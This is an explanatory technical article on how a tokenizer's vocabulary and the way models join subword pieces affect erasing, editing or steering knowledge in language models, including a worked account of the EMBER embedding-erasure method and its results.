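# How a tokenizer's vocabulary affects the control and removal of knowledge in language models

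## Tokens, vocabularies and what it means to remove knowledge

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are numbered units that often represent a word or part of a word. The model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens, and a separate program called the tokenizer converts text into these tokens and back. Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model. Some names have a dedicated token that represents the whole name, while others have only a subword split, a sequence of several tokens that are also used in other words.

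Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. The vocabulary determines which learned vectors represent a name in the model's input and output, so it could plausibly make removal easier or harder. This raises the questions of whether a concept with its own token is easier to erase or steer than one whose name is split, and whether developers can design a vocabulary that makes dangerous or private knowledge easier to remove later. No known experiment varies only whether a concept has its own token and then measures erasure, so the answers must rely on partial evidence.

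### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to words because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle words outside them. The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of adjacent symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting the developer chooses.

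The code printed by Sennrich and colleagues includes a corpus small enough to work through by hand: *low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. Each word ends with a marker, written here as •. At the start, *e* is followed by *s* nine times, six in *newest* and three in *widest*. Two other pairs are equally frequent and none is more frequent, so the code merges whichever of the three comes first in the corpus. Ten merges give the following.

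| Merge | Pair | Count | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + • | 9 | est• |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est• | 6 | newest• |
| 9 | low + • | 5 | low• |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The words *newest* and *low* now have their own tokens. The rarer *widest* is still split into wi + d + est•, and *lower* into low + e + r + •. The vocabulary contains eleven original symbols and ten merged ones, for a total of 21 entries. Two more merges would have given *widest* its own token, and another three after that would have given *lower* one. Which words get their own token therefore depends on when the developer stops merging.

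To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. The word *lowest*, which is not in the corpus, becomes low + est•, sharing its first piece with *lower* and its second with *widest*.

Real vocabularies are much larger. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists 32,000 entries for Llama 2, 50,257 for GPT-2, 128,256 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for the first Gemma models.

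### One name, many token sequences

A dedicated token for a name covers only one of the name's written forms. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so a word after a space and the same word after a quotation mark are different strings. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) gives the example of *together* in cl100k, a tokenizer that OpenAI released in 2022. The word is one token when a space precedes it, but otherwise splits into to + gether. Capitalization adds more forms, since *The*, *the* and *THE* are usually separate and unrelated entries, and a word can appear in as many as six forms. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each.

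Each form has its own embedding, learned from its own occurrences. Land and Meister also count 5,178 words that are a single token in one form and two or more pieces in the other. For those words, whether the concept has a dedicated token depends on the form, and editing one vocabulary entry leaves the other form unchanged.

Writing a name in another script changes its tokens altogether. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, gave models two names and asked whether they belonged to the same person. The tokenizers split names in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, into about three times as many tokens as their Latin forms. When asked in Marathi, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin script and 8.5% in Devanagari. Automatic transliteration into Latin letters cut the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4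 but did not reliably improve recognition, so the experiment does not support blaming the gap on the extra tokens. The transliterations almost never matched the spellings people use, which suggests that a familiar spelling matters more than a low token count.

Even a fixed string in a fixed script has many possible token sequences. In the small vocabulary above, the single token low• could also be written as low + •, lo + w + •, or four single symbols. The tokenizer always produces low•, which is the standard segmentation (called "canonical" in the literature). *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple test for it. Let κ turn tokens into text and τ turn text into tokens. A token sequence δ is standard exactly when τ(κ(δ)) = δ, that is, when decoding and re-encoding returns the same sequence. In GPT-2's vocabulary, t + he fails because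 it decodes to *the*, which re-encodes as one token. The standard segmentation is not always intuitive. GPT-2 encodes *Thing* as T + hing, although Th + ing is available.

The number of nonstandard token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. None of them appear in training, but models can often handle them anyway. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly re-split the prompts of 20 benchmarks and found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. Splitting the prompts into single characters lowered these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. So if a removal method damages a name's dedicated token, the model may still be able to read the name from smaller tokens.

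### The path of a token through the model

If a tokenizer splits *lowest* into low + est•, it replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The model uses each number to select a row of its embedding matrix E, which has one row per token. That row is the token's input embedding. The model therefore receives *lowest* as two vectors, each of which it also uses for other words that contain the same token.

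The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, so the vector for est• can also reflect low. Early layers join the pieces of a split word in this way. The second, the feed-forward layer or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. According to earlier work summarised in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), the MLP layers play a key part in recalling facts, while a nontrivial share of a model's knowledge sits in the token embeddings.

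After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector h by the output matrix U, which has one column per token. The product hU gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program running the model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

To write a name that the tokenizer splits, a model must therefore predict several tokens in a row. The probability of *lowest* is the probability of low multiplied by the probability of est• given low, whereas a dedicated token would need only one prediction. A perfect model would give the word the same probability either way. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures how far real models depart from this by comparing strings that just made it into the vocabulary with strings that just missed.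 The merges stop at an arbitrary point, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Being in the vocabulary made a string about 17 times more probable in a model with 57 million parameters outside its embeddings, and about 2.7 times more probable in one with 850 million. All of these models are small by current standards, and the result concerns how readily a model writes a string, which is separate from what it has learned about the thing the string names.

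Some models tie their embeddings, which means they use a single matrix for both ends of this path. U is then the transpose of E, and each token has one vector for both input and output. Untied models use two separate matrices. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 and Gemma tie their embeddings, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, and those with 8 billion or more have untied ones.

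The difference matters to anyone who plans to edit a token's vector. In an untied model, the input and output vectors of the same token are largely orthogonal, as *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports, so an edit to one need not affect the other. In a tied model, any edit changes both functions, and the shared vector mostly reflects its output role. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After the best linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output matrix and 0.53 with the untied input matrix. Training signals from the output side dominate the shared matrix early in training, and scaling up the signals from the input side reduced the bias toward the output role.

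Training also updates the two matrices differently. Land and Bartolo explain that every training step adjusts the output vectors of all tokens, if only to lower the probability of the wrong ones. If the matrices are untied, an input row gets a learning signal only when its token appears in the text. A token that appeared in the tokenizer's corpus but not in the model's training data therefore keeps a nearly untrained input row. The best-known example is *SolidGoldMagikarp*, a dedicated token in GPT-2's vocabulary that GPT-J, a later model with the same tokenizer, could not handle. Land and Bartolo found that such tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary.

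### Three things that removal can mean

A model can fail to recognize a name when the token for it is under-trained. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) describes Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, some of them from adult content, that the model could neither explain nor repeat on request. GPT-4-turbo, whose vocabulary lacks those tokens, repeated the same strings perfectly and could explain almost all of them. This comparison traces the failure to the vocabulary entry, but because it involves two different models, it doesn't show what GPT-4o had learned about the subject matter.

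A system may also be unable to write a name. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", as Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*. According to ZME Science, it still talked freely about David de Rothschild, whom users first suspected of being behind the block. OpenAI said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and soon lifted the block, but other names, including the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's, still triggered the error, as The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* noted. Nothing in this episode suggests that the model had lost any knowledge.

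The third possibility is that the model has lost the facts themselves, which is the hardest to establish. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a formal reason. It derives an upper bound on how much of a sensitive fact an observer can recover from the model's output, and a lower bound on how much remains in its internal states. Changing the part of the model that produces the output can make the upper bound very small, but the lower bound depends only on the layers beneath that part and stays above zero regardless of the change.

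The main techniques differ in which of these outcomes they produce. Erasure changes the model's weights so that it no longer has the facts, under any spelling of the name. Knowledge editing also changes the weights, but aims to replace a chosen fact, so the model still reads and writes the name but gives a different answer about it. Steering changes the model's behaviour through its inputs or internal vectors, without retraining it. It can keep a name or topic out of the output, but the knowledge remains stored in the model.

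"Unlearning" is commonly used to mean erasure, but its proper meaning is disputed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word for a stricter goal. Given training data D and a precisely specified part F to forget, the altered model should be indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from one trained from scratch on D without F. Most work on removing concepts does not attempt this, and arguably could not, because naming a concept does not specify which data to forget. "Forget Stephen King" might cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or the films other people made. Most experiments on tokens and embeddings fit the looser meaning, erasure, but success in that sense does not establish that the training data has lost its influence.

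### Measuring removal

Suslik and colleagues use measures that recur in this field, including efficacy, which is how thoroughly the target knowledge disappears. They ask four-option multiple-choice questions about a concept such as Harry Potter, and complete erasure should reduce accuracy to 25%, the level expected from guessing. They also ask the questions without options, to test whether the model can produce an answer as well as recognise one. The two scores can differ widely, so open questions alone can make knowledge seem nearly gone when the model can still recognise many of the answers. After an erasure method called RMU, which pushes the model's internal states for the concept towards random vectors, Gemma-2-2B answered 7.3% of the open questions correctly but still picked the right option 43.4% of the time.

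A low score can mislead in other ways. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every question passes a test of efficacy without resembling a model that never saw the data. A model can also give wrong answers while retaining usable information. In the Devanagari experiment, Gopal and colleagues raised the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs) from 52.5% to 87.9% by adding one constant to its preference for "yes" over "no".

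Specificity is how well an edit preserves other knowledge. Knowledge close to the target is the hardest to preserve, so after erasing Harry Potter, Suslik and colleagues test the model on other fantasy novels. They also use MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic questions, to detect general damage. Efficacy means little without specificity, since a model too damaged to use would also score at chance on questions about the target.

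Experimenters use the relearning test to check whether the knowledge is gone or only inaccessible. They briefly train the altered model on a few paragraphs related to the concept, then ask it the same questions again. In tests of earlier erasure methods on Llama-3.1-8B, this training brought accuracy back up to between 70% and 76%. Such a rebound suggests that the knowledge survived the erasure, provided the paragraphs do not supply the answers.

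## Finding how a concept is split and where its pieces are joined

Before editing a model to remove a concept, a developer has to find out which tokens the model receives when someone mentions the concept. This requires only the tokenizer and takes a few seconds. If the concept's name is split into several tokens, finding where the model combines them is harder.

### Checking the tokens in a name

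The developer first lists the concept's full name, nicknames, alternative spellings, plurals and other inflections, and names in other languages and scripts. They run each one through the tokenizer, with and without a leading space and with different capitalization, and count the tokens. They then look for other words that contain the same tokens.

It is hard to guess from a word's spelling how a tokenizer will split it. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Llama 2. The model's tokenizer splits *northeastern* into n + ort + he + astern, so neither "north" nor "east" is a piece. It splits *Hawaii* into Hawai + i, but *hawaii* into ha + w + ai + i.

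Most names are split into several tokens. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) found that the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of research models, used two or more tokens for 87% of the labelled names in a standard set of test sentences, with a median of three. Translating English text into another language usually increases the number of tokens. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) report that with the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same text takes 4.46 times as many tokens in Hindi as in English and 9.79 times as many in Odia. A concept that has its own token in English may therefore be split into many pieces in another language.

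An edit aimed at one word could damage other words that share its tokens. GPT-2 splits *sapiens* into sap + iens and *Aliens* into Al + iens, so any change to the embedding of iens affects both words. *LAMB* (2026), a paper on a language model for Latin, describes the general pattern in explaining why the choice of tokenizer affects name recognition. When a name has its own token, the information that the word is a name is concentrated in that one rare token. If the tokenizer instead splits the name into pieces that ordinary words also use, only the combination of pieces carries that information.

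### How the model joins the pieces

A model that receives sap + iens has to identify the two vectors as parts of one word. Researchers call this detokenization. The most detailed account is *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), which studies it mainly in Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model.

To have a known right answer to compare against, they took English words that have their own token and fed each one to the model twice, once whole and once artificially split. Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the last piece with the whole word's vector. The cosine similarity of the two, which they call canonicity, measures how well the model has rebuilt the word. It also predicts the model's output. The most likely next token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time among the lowest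 fifth.

Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones that share a piece. For example, the model rebuilds *poor* well from po + or (0.91) but *error* badly from err + or (0.48). To find the components responsible, they used activation patching. They copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed run, let the rest of the computation continue, and checked how far the result moved towards *poor*. Both words end in the same piece, so the relevant difference at that position has to come from the earlier piece, and only attention can bring it there. Copying the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) closed 53% of the gap between the two runs, more than any other single component did.

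Other pairs share their first piece, such as *folder* (fo + lder, rebuilt well) and *food* (fo + od, rebuilt badly). For these pairs, attention carries almost the same signal in both runs, and copying it closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer-1 MLP's output closed 53%.

These results show how the model processes *po* + *or*. At layer 1, attention adds a signal about *po* to the vector for *or*. The MLP in the same layer combines that signal with the original vector for *or*, and the result is closer to the model's representation of *poor*.

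Three attention heads, which are parallel units with their own learned weights, account for most of the signal from attention, and their output has a cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. Attention therefore supplies a little information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines the pieces. The effect is largely specific to split words. When Busigin and Pinter applied the same intervention to ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

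Words split into more tokens need more steps because the middle tokens pass information about the first token to the last. Corrupting all the middle positions lowered the score by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words.

Some of the links between pieces are visible in a model's weights, without running any text through it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, analysed the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2. The attention that token i pays to an earlier token j depends on a score, which they broke down into six terms. The one that captures the affinity between the two tokens is

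e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)

where e_i and e_j are the tokens' input embeddings, W is a matrix of learned weights belonging to one attention head, and the σ terms are scaling factors. Other terms depend on position and favour nearby tokens.

Kamoda and colleagues set the current token to iens and calculated this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. One head ranked sap first and Al second. When the current token was Jackson, the same head ranked Peter, Jesse and Michael highest. Its scores predicted which pairs are common in web text with an average AUROC of 0.88 across all current tokens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

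One matrix holds the links for sapiens, aliens and several people called Jackson, so there is no separate entry to delete when removing any one of them. The analysis examines a single layer and does not explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words.

### How many layers joining takes

Busigin and Pinter repeated their tests on twelve models from eight families. All twelve use attention to carry the signal and MLPs to compose it, but the number of layers they need varies with how they represent word order. Models with rotary position encoding, which makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens, need one to five layers. Models with learned absolute positions, which add a trained vector for each place in the text, need five to ten. No other property they compared, including size, training data and tokenizer, separates the two groups.

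For six of the models, the table shows the layer by which the vector at the last piece carries enough information to close 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi, a penalty for distance | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
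| OPT-6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT2-XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Busigin and Pinter suggest that attention can pick out the preceding token in one step when it has direct access to distances, but they did not test this. The newest of the twelve models, Gemma 2, is from 2024, and none has much more than 7 billion parameters, so the exact layers may differ in current models.

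In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the vector after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. The first-layer affinities that Kamoda and colleagues found in their weight-based analysis are therefore probably the start of a much longer process.

A simple probe can predict from these early layers whether joining will succeed. Busigin and Pinter averaged the vectors of successful splits, subtracted the average for failed ones, and scored new words by how far they lie in that direction. In Llama2-7B, this gave an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. They left out the middle 60% of words, whose outcomes were less clear-cut, which made the test easier than classifying every word. Across all twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context. In principle, a developer could extend the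 tokenization check by using such a probe to find which spellings of a name the model joins.

### An inner lexicon larger than the vocabulary

Busigin and Pinter could only study words that have their own token, because they needed the whole word for comparison. Most names do not have one. Two 2024 studies looked at words and names that the tokenizer always splits, and both found signs that models represent many of them as units. The words and names that a model represents this way are called its inner lexicon.

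In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama2-7B distinguishes real words from plausible sequences of pieces. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. A classifier given only the vector for the last piece told the two groups apart with up to 89% accuracy. Accuracy was 61% with the vector for the second-to-last piece, which suggests that the model recognizes a word once it is complete and doesn't just detect familiar sequences.

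They then tested whether that last vector identifies the particular word. They put it in place of the word in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat that word. If the model wrote out all the original pieces, the vector must have identified the word. The model did so for 64% of split words at the best layers, 5 to 7, and for 77.4% in at least one layer.

The inner lexicon can also work with words that are split in unusual ways. When Kaplan and colleagues artificially split words that have their own tokens, the vector at the last piece matched the original word's embedding in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. With typos, which also change how the tokenizer splits a word, the match rate reached about 40% at the best layer.

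Feucht and colleagues found different evidence of the same process in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained probes to take the vector at one position and identify the token there or a neighbouring one. At the last token of a familiar name, such as Wars in *Star Wars*, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. The same happened at the end of ordinary words split into several tokens, but there was no such sharp drop at other tokens. They call this "erasure", though it does not refer to removing knowledge from a model. They take it as a sign that the model overwrites information about the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole.

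They also tried to use the drop to list the contents of the inner lexicon, scoring token sequences by how much information about their pieces disappears. The method produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b from 500 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 44.9% were split words or names, but they made up less than 2% of the split words and names in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and many of the rest were longer phrases. A developer therefore could not rely on this method to find a particular concept.

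A model can join some of the pieces before it joins them all. Mehta and colleagues give the example of *Layla*, which the tokenizer splits into L + ay + la. The model forms *Lay* at the second piece in the first layer, then the full name at the last piece in the fifth layer.

In these studies, the joined word appears at the last piece in the early to middle layers, but the researchers disagree about how the MLPs produce it. Kaplan and colleagues say the MLPs retrieve the word from memory. When Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the output of the layer-1 MLP up and down, the quality of the rebuilt word changed smoothly, with no threshold at which a stored word appeared. They argue that this rules out a lookup of discrete entries. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because Kaplan and colleagues also describe the lexicon as "soft", with each word built from several vectors and possibly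 stored in more than one layer. On either account, a developer should not expect to find one stored item per word.

### What joining means for removal

A concept whose name is split into subwords can still have a single internal representation, but the embedding matrix does not contain it. The model computes it each time it reads the name, using weights that it also uses for other words. An edit to the embeddings can change only the vectors for the pieces. A method that targets the whole concept has to act at the last token of the name, after the pieces have joined. In Llama2-7B, that means after about layer 2 for a two-token word and about layer 6 for a six-token word.

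An edit made after the pieces are joined could cover several written forms at once, because artificial splits and some typos lead to much the same representation as the normal spelling. Joined representations are complete enough that Kaplan and colleagues turned them into working entries for new tokens.

The same robustness makes edits to a dedicated token less effective. If an edit damaged the embedding of *poor*, the early layers could probably still rebuild the word from po + or, although none of these experiments tested this.

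A developer could instead try to stop the pieces from joining. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by artificially splitting the names of countries and asking the model for each country's capital. The model answered 88% of the questions correctly. When they cancelled the few MLP updates that carried the country's name, about 5% of the layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Cancelling the same number of random updates lowered it only to 74%.

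This small intervention had a large effect, but it is a poor template for erasing knowledge. It blocked the route from a split name to the fact without altering the model's stored knowledge of capitals. Someone who reached that knowledge by another route, such as the country's dedicated token, would presumably still get the answer.

### When joining fails

Some splits lead the model to mistake the end of one word for the start of another. Busigin and Pinter found that ad + vanced works almost as well as the single token for *advanced*, but after advance + d the model predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the d began *draft* or *diet*. Similarly, media + n fails to produce *median*, and the model continues the n with "ation". The tokenizer would not normally produce these splits, but a model may also fail to join the pieces of an oddly spelled name. It may then fail a question about that name even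 if no one has removed any knowledge. Testers can guard against this by asking the same question, with the same spelling, before and after the edit.

Joining can also fail under the tokenizer's standard segmentation. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, 22.6% of split words did not emerge as whole words from any layer. Mehta and colleagues used the same technique in fourteen languages and found lower success rates in larger collections of text, which contain more rare words. They also got weaker results in smaller models and in languages the model does not officially support.

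For names, the best evidence comes from Morand and colleagues. They took the vector at the last token of a name and trained a single-vector prompt to make the model write out the name from it. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, but only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the ability is largely specific to meaningful units. Success depended mainly on how often the name appears in a large collection of training text, and much less on its number of tokens. The last vector was usually enough to recover a frequent name, much as if the name had been in the vocabulary, but often not enough to recover a rare one.

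Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, reproduced 93% of names when Morand and colleagues also gave it the original sentence, up from 64% without it. The model does not need to store a whole rare name in one vector if it can copy the name's pieces from the sentence.

The failures suggest that partial information often survives. Phi-2 turned *David Boon* into "J. Boon", *Wenchang* into "Changsha", another Chinese city, and *Rangoon* into "Yangon", the city's current name. Exact matching therefore understates what the last vector contains. A model could store facts about a person even if it cannot reproduce the name from that vector.

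Rare names are important for removal because most private individuals have little written about them. A developer cannot assume that the last token of such a name holds a complete representation, so an edit there may miss information that the model still uses from the earlier pieces or the surrounding text. Averaging the vectors of all the pieces does not solve the problem. In Phi-2, the average was better than the last token's vector for recovering the name but worse for deriving related facts, such as the country where a landmark stands.

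Frequency also complicates any comparison between dedicated tokens and subword splits. Byte-pair encoding gives dedicated tokens to frequent strings, and when names are split, models join the frequent ones most reliably. If a concept with its own token is easier to edit, the reason could be the token or that the model has seen the name more often.

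## Erasing a concept from its token embeddings

Once a developer knows which tokens a model receives when someone mentions a concept, the most direct way to erase the concept is to edit those tokens' input embeddings. Most erasure methods change the MLP layers and leave the embeddings unchanged. Suslik and colleagues suspected that this is one reason erased knowledge returns so easily after a little retraining. Their method, EMBER ("embedding erasure"), removes a concept from the embeddings and can be combined with methods that edit the MLP layers.

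### How EMBER works

For each concept, Suslik and colleagues took 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about it and 300 neutral sentences from elsewhere in English Wikipedia. They ran both sets through the tokenizer and listed every distinct token. They labeled a token "concept" if it occurred only in the first set, "neutral" if it occurred only in the second, and "both" if it occurred in both.

EMBER then looks for directions that the embeddings of related tokens share. It places the embeddings of the listed tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix A and approximates A as a product of two smaller matrices:

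A ≈ ZY

Each column z_i of Z is a direction in embedding space, called a feature. Each column of Y corresponds to one token, and the entry Y_it is the amount of feature i in token t. Suslik and colleagues used 100 features for Gemma-2-2B-it and 200 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose embeddings have more dimensions.

EMBER keeps only the 1% of entries in each row of Y with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero, because otherwise most features would contribute a little to most tokens and would be hard to interpret. If the sentences contain 5,000 distinct tokens, each feature can contribute to at most 50 of those tokens. No formula gives the best Z and Y under this rule, so the program alternates between solving for Z with Y fixed and solving for Y with Z fixed. It applies the 1% rule after each update of Y and stops when the approximation no longer improves.

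Most of the resulting features have nothing to do with the target concept. To find the relevant ones, EMBER compares how strongly each feature appears in the two kinds of token:

ρ_i = (average of |Y_it| over concept tokens) / (average of |Y_it| over neutral tokens)

EMBER discards every feature with a ratio of 2 or less. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, checks the remaining features in two steps. It first describes what a feature's strongest tokens have in common, without being given the target concept. A separate prompt then gives it only that description and the concept's name, and it judges whether the description is distinctive of the concept. The steps are separate because a model given *wizard* and *Harry Potter* together might connect them even if the feature was about wizards in general. EMBER keeps the features that Gemini accepts with a confidence of at least 0.85, which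 leaves one to three per concept in Gemma and one to seven in Llama.

The last step subtracts these features from the embedding e_t of each concept token:

e_t ← e_t − δ Σ Y_it z_i

The sum includes only the accepted features, and δ sets the strength of the edit. A value of 1 removes exactly the amount the factorization found, and a larger value pushes that amount past zero. Suslik and colleagues tried eight values between 0.5 and 200 and chose the best one for each concept, using a score that combines erasure of the concept, retention of other knowledge and coherent writing. Finding the features takes about 7 seconds per concept on Gemma and 18 on Llama, and tuning δ takes about ten minutes.

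### A worked subtraction

Three dimensions are enough to show what the formula does. Suppose a developer wants to erase Harry Potter and the factorization finds two features, z₁ = (1, 0, 2) for names from the novels and z₂ = (0, 2, 1) for men's first names in general. Only z₁ passes the checks. The two tokens below have these invented embeddings:

Hogwarts = 2z₁ + (0.1, 0.2, 0) = (2.1, 0.2, 4)

Harry = 0.5z₁ + 2z₂ + (0.1, 0, 0) = (0.6, 4, 3)

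The final vector in each sum is the part the factorization did not capture, and EMBER leaves it in place. Subtracting z₁ at different strengths gives the following.

| δ | Hogwarts | Harry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | (2.1, 0.2, 4) | (0.6, 4, 3) |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.2, 0) | (0.1, 4, 2) |
| 2 | (−1.9, 0.2, −4) | (−0.4, 4, 1) |
| 50 | (−97.9, 0.2, −196) | (−24.4, 4, −47) |

At δ = 1, the subtracted vector is 99% as long as the original embedding for *Hogwarts* and 22% as long for *Harry*, so *Hogwarts* loses almost all of its embedding while *Harry* remains recognisable as a man's name. At δ = 2, each token's z₁ component has its original size but the opposite sign. At δ = 50, this reversed component dominates both vectors.

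Erasure kept improving quickly up to a δ of about 50 in both models, so high values matter in practice. On Llama, damage to other knowledge also began to grow faster around that point. EMBER's strongest edits therefore turn an embedding away from the concept, rather than only deleting a component from it.

### What the labels mean for split names

EMBER edits only tokens labeled "concept", so when the tokenizer splits a name, EMBER can edit only the pieces that are rare enough to be missing from the neutral sentences. Common pieces such as *or* are likely to appear in those sentences, so they get the label "both" and keep their embeddings.

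The tokens that Suslik and colleagues tested do include such pieces, among them *demort*, evidently from *Voldemort*, and, for golf, *muss*, which may come from the Scottish course at Musselburgh. EMBER would have nothing to edit in a name made entirely of common pieces, although it could still edit other tokens related to the concept. For Harry Potter in Gemma, EMBER removes a feature that is a cluster of proper nouns, including *Hogwarts*, *Dumbledore*, *Voldemort* and *Hermione*.

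The selection also depends on which tokens happen to occur in the sentences. EMBER edited the token *Harry* in Gemma, so that token cannot have occurred in the 300 neutral sentences, even though Harry is a common name. If a capitalized or unspaced form of a name does not occur in the concept sentences, EMBER leaves its separate embedding unchanged.

### Editing the embeddings alone

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball, uranium, heroin and World War II. They compared it with two simpler edits to the same tokens. One replaces each embedding with the vocabulary's average embedding, and the other adds random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edit for that token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

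| Edit | Gemma, concept | Gemma, similar topics | Llama, concept | Llama, similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 92.4 |
| EMBER | 49.4 | 86.4 | 45.8 | 85.4 |
| Average embedding | 62.8 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 88.4 |
| Noise | 62.2 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 90.6 |

On questions about the erased concept, EMBER removed about half of Gemma's advantage over guessing and nearly two thirds of Llama's. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.5 points in Gemma and 1.4 in Llama. Editing a few dozen embeddings can suppress a good deal of knowledge, but the models still answered almost half of the questions about the concept correctly.

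With the average embedding, both models still answered well over 60% of the questions correctly, even though a token with that embedding carries no information about the concept or anything else. The facts are presumably stored in later layers, and the other words in a question are often enough to retrieve them. EMBER leaves more of each embedding in place and still lowers accuracy further. Suslik and colleagues explain that the simpler edits spread their changes over irrelevant directions and leave much of the concept intact. That fits the result for noise, but not for the average embedding, which erases the whole row. Over-subtraction may better explain that case, since a token that points away from the concept could make the model less likely to recall it.

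EMBER's advantage over the average embedding is smaller when the models have to write their own answers. EMBER lowered accuracy on these questions from 52.3% to 25.3% in Gemma and from 67.1% to 35.8% in Llama. Using the average embedding instead lowered it to 29.6% in Gemma and 40.9% in Llama, so disabling the tokens accounts for most of the effect.

Suslik and colleagues report accuracy only as averages over concepts, so these tests cannot show whether concepts with dedicated tokens are easier to erase. They do list how many embedding features passed the checks for each concept. Averaging those counts, which they do not do themselves, gives 2.5 features per concept in Llama, both for the ten concepts with one-word names and for the eight with longer names. In Gemma, the average is 1.8 for one-word names and 1.5 for longer names. However, one-word names are not always single tokens, and the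 number of features does not measure how well the erasure worked.

Comparing the two models is no more conclusive. Gemma's vocabulary is twice as large as Llama's, so it should contain more whole names, but EMBER used alone had a larger effect on Llama. The models also differ in size, training and the number of features used.

### Methods that edit the MLP layers

Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with four methods that edit the MLP layers. The oldest, RMU, trains a few consecutive layers to push the concept's internal states towards random vectors. A second training goal keeps the states for neutral text as they were. RMU acts on the whole internal state, so it can also disturb related knowledge that uses the same states.

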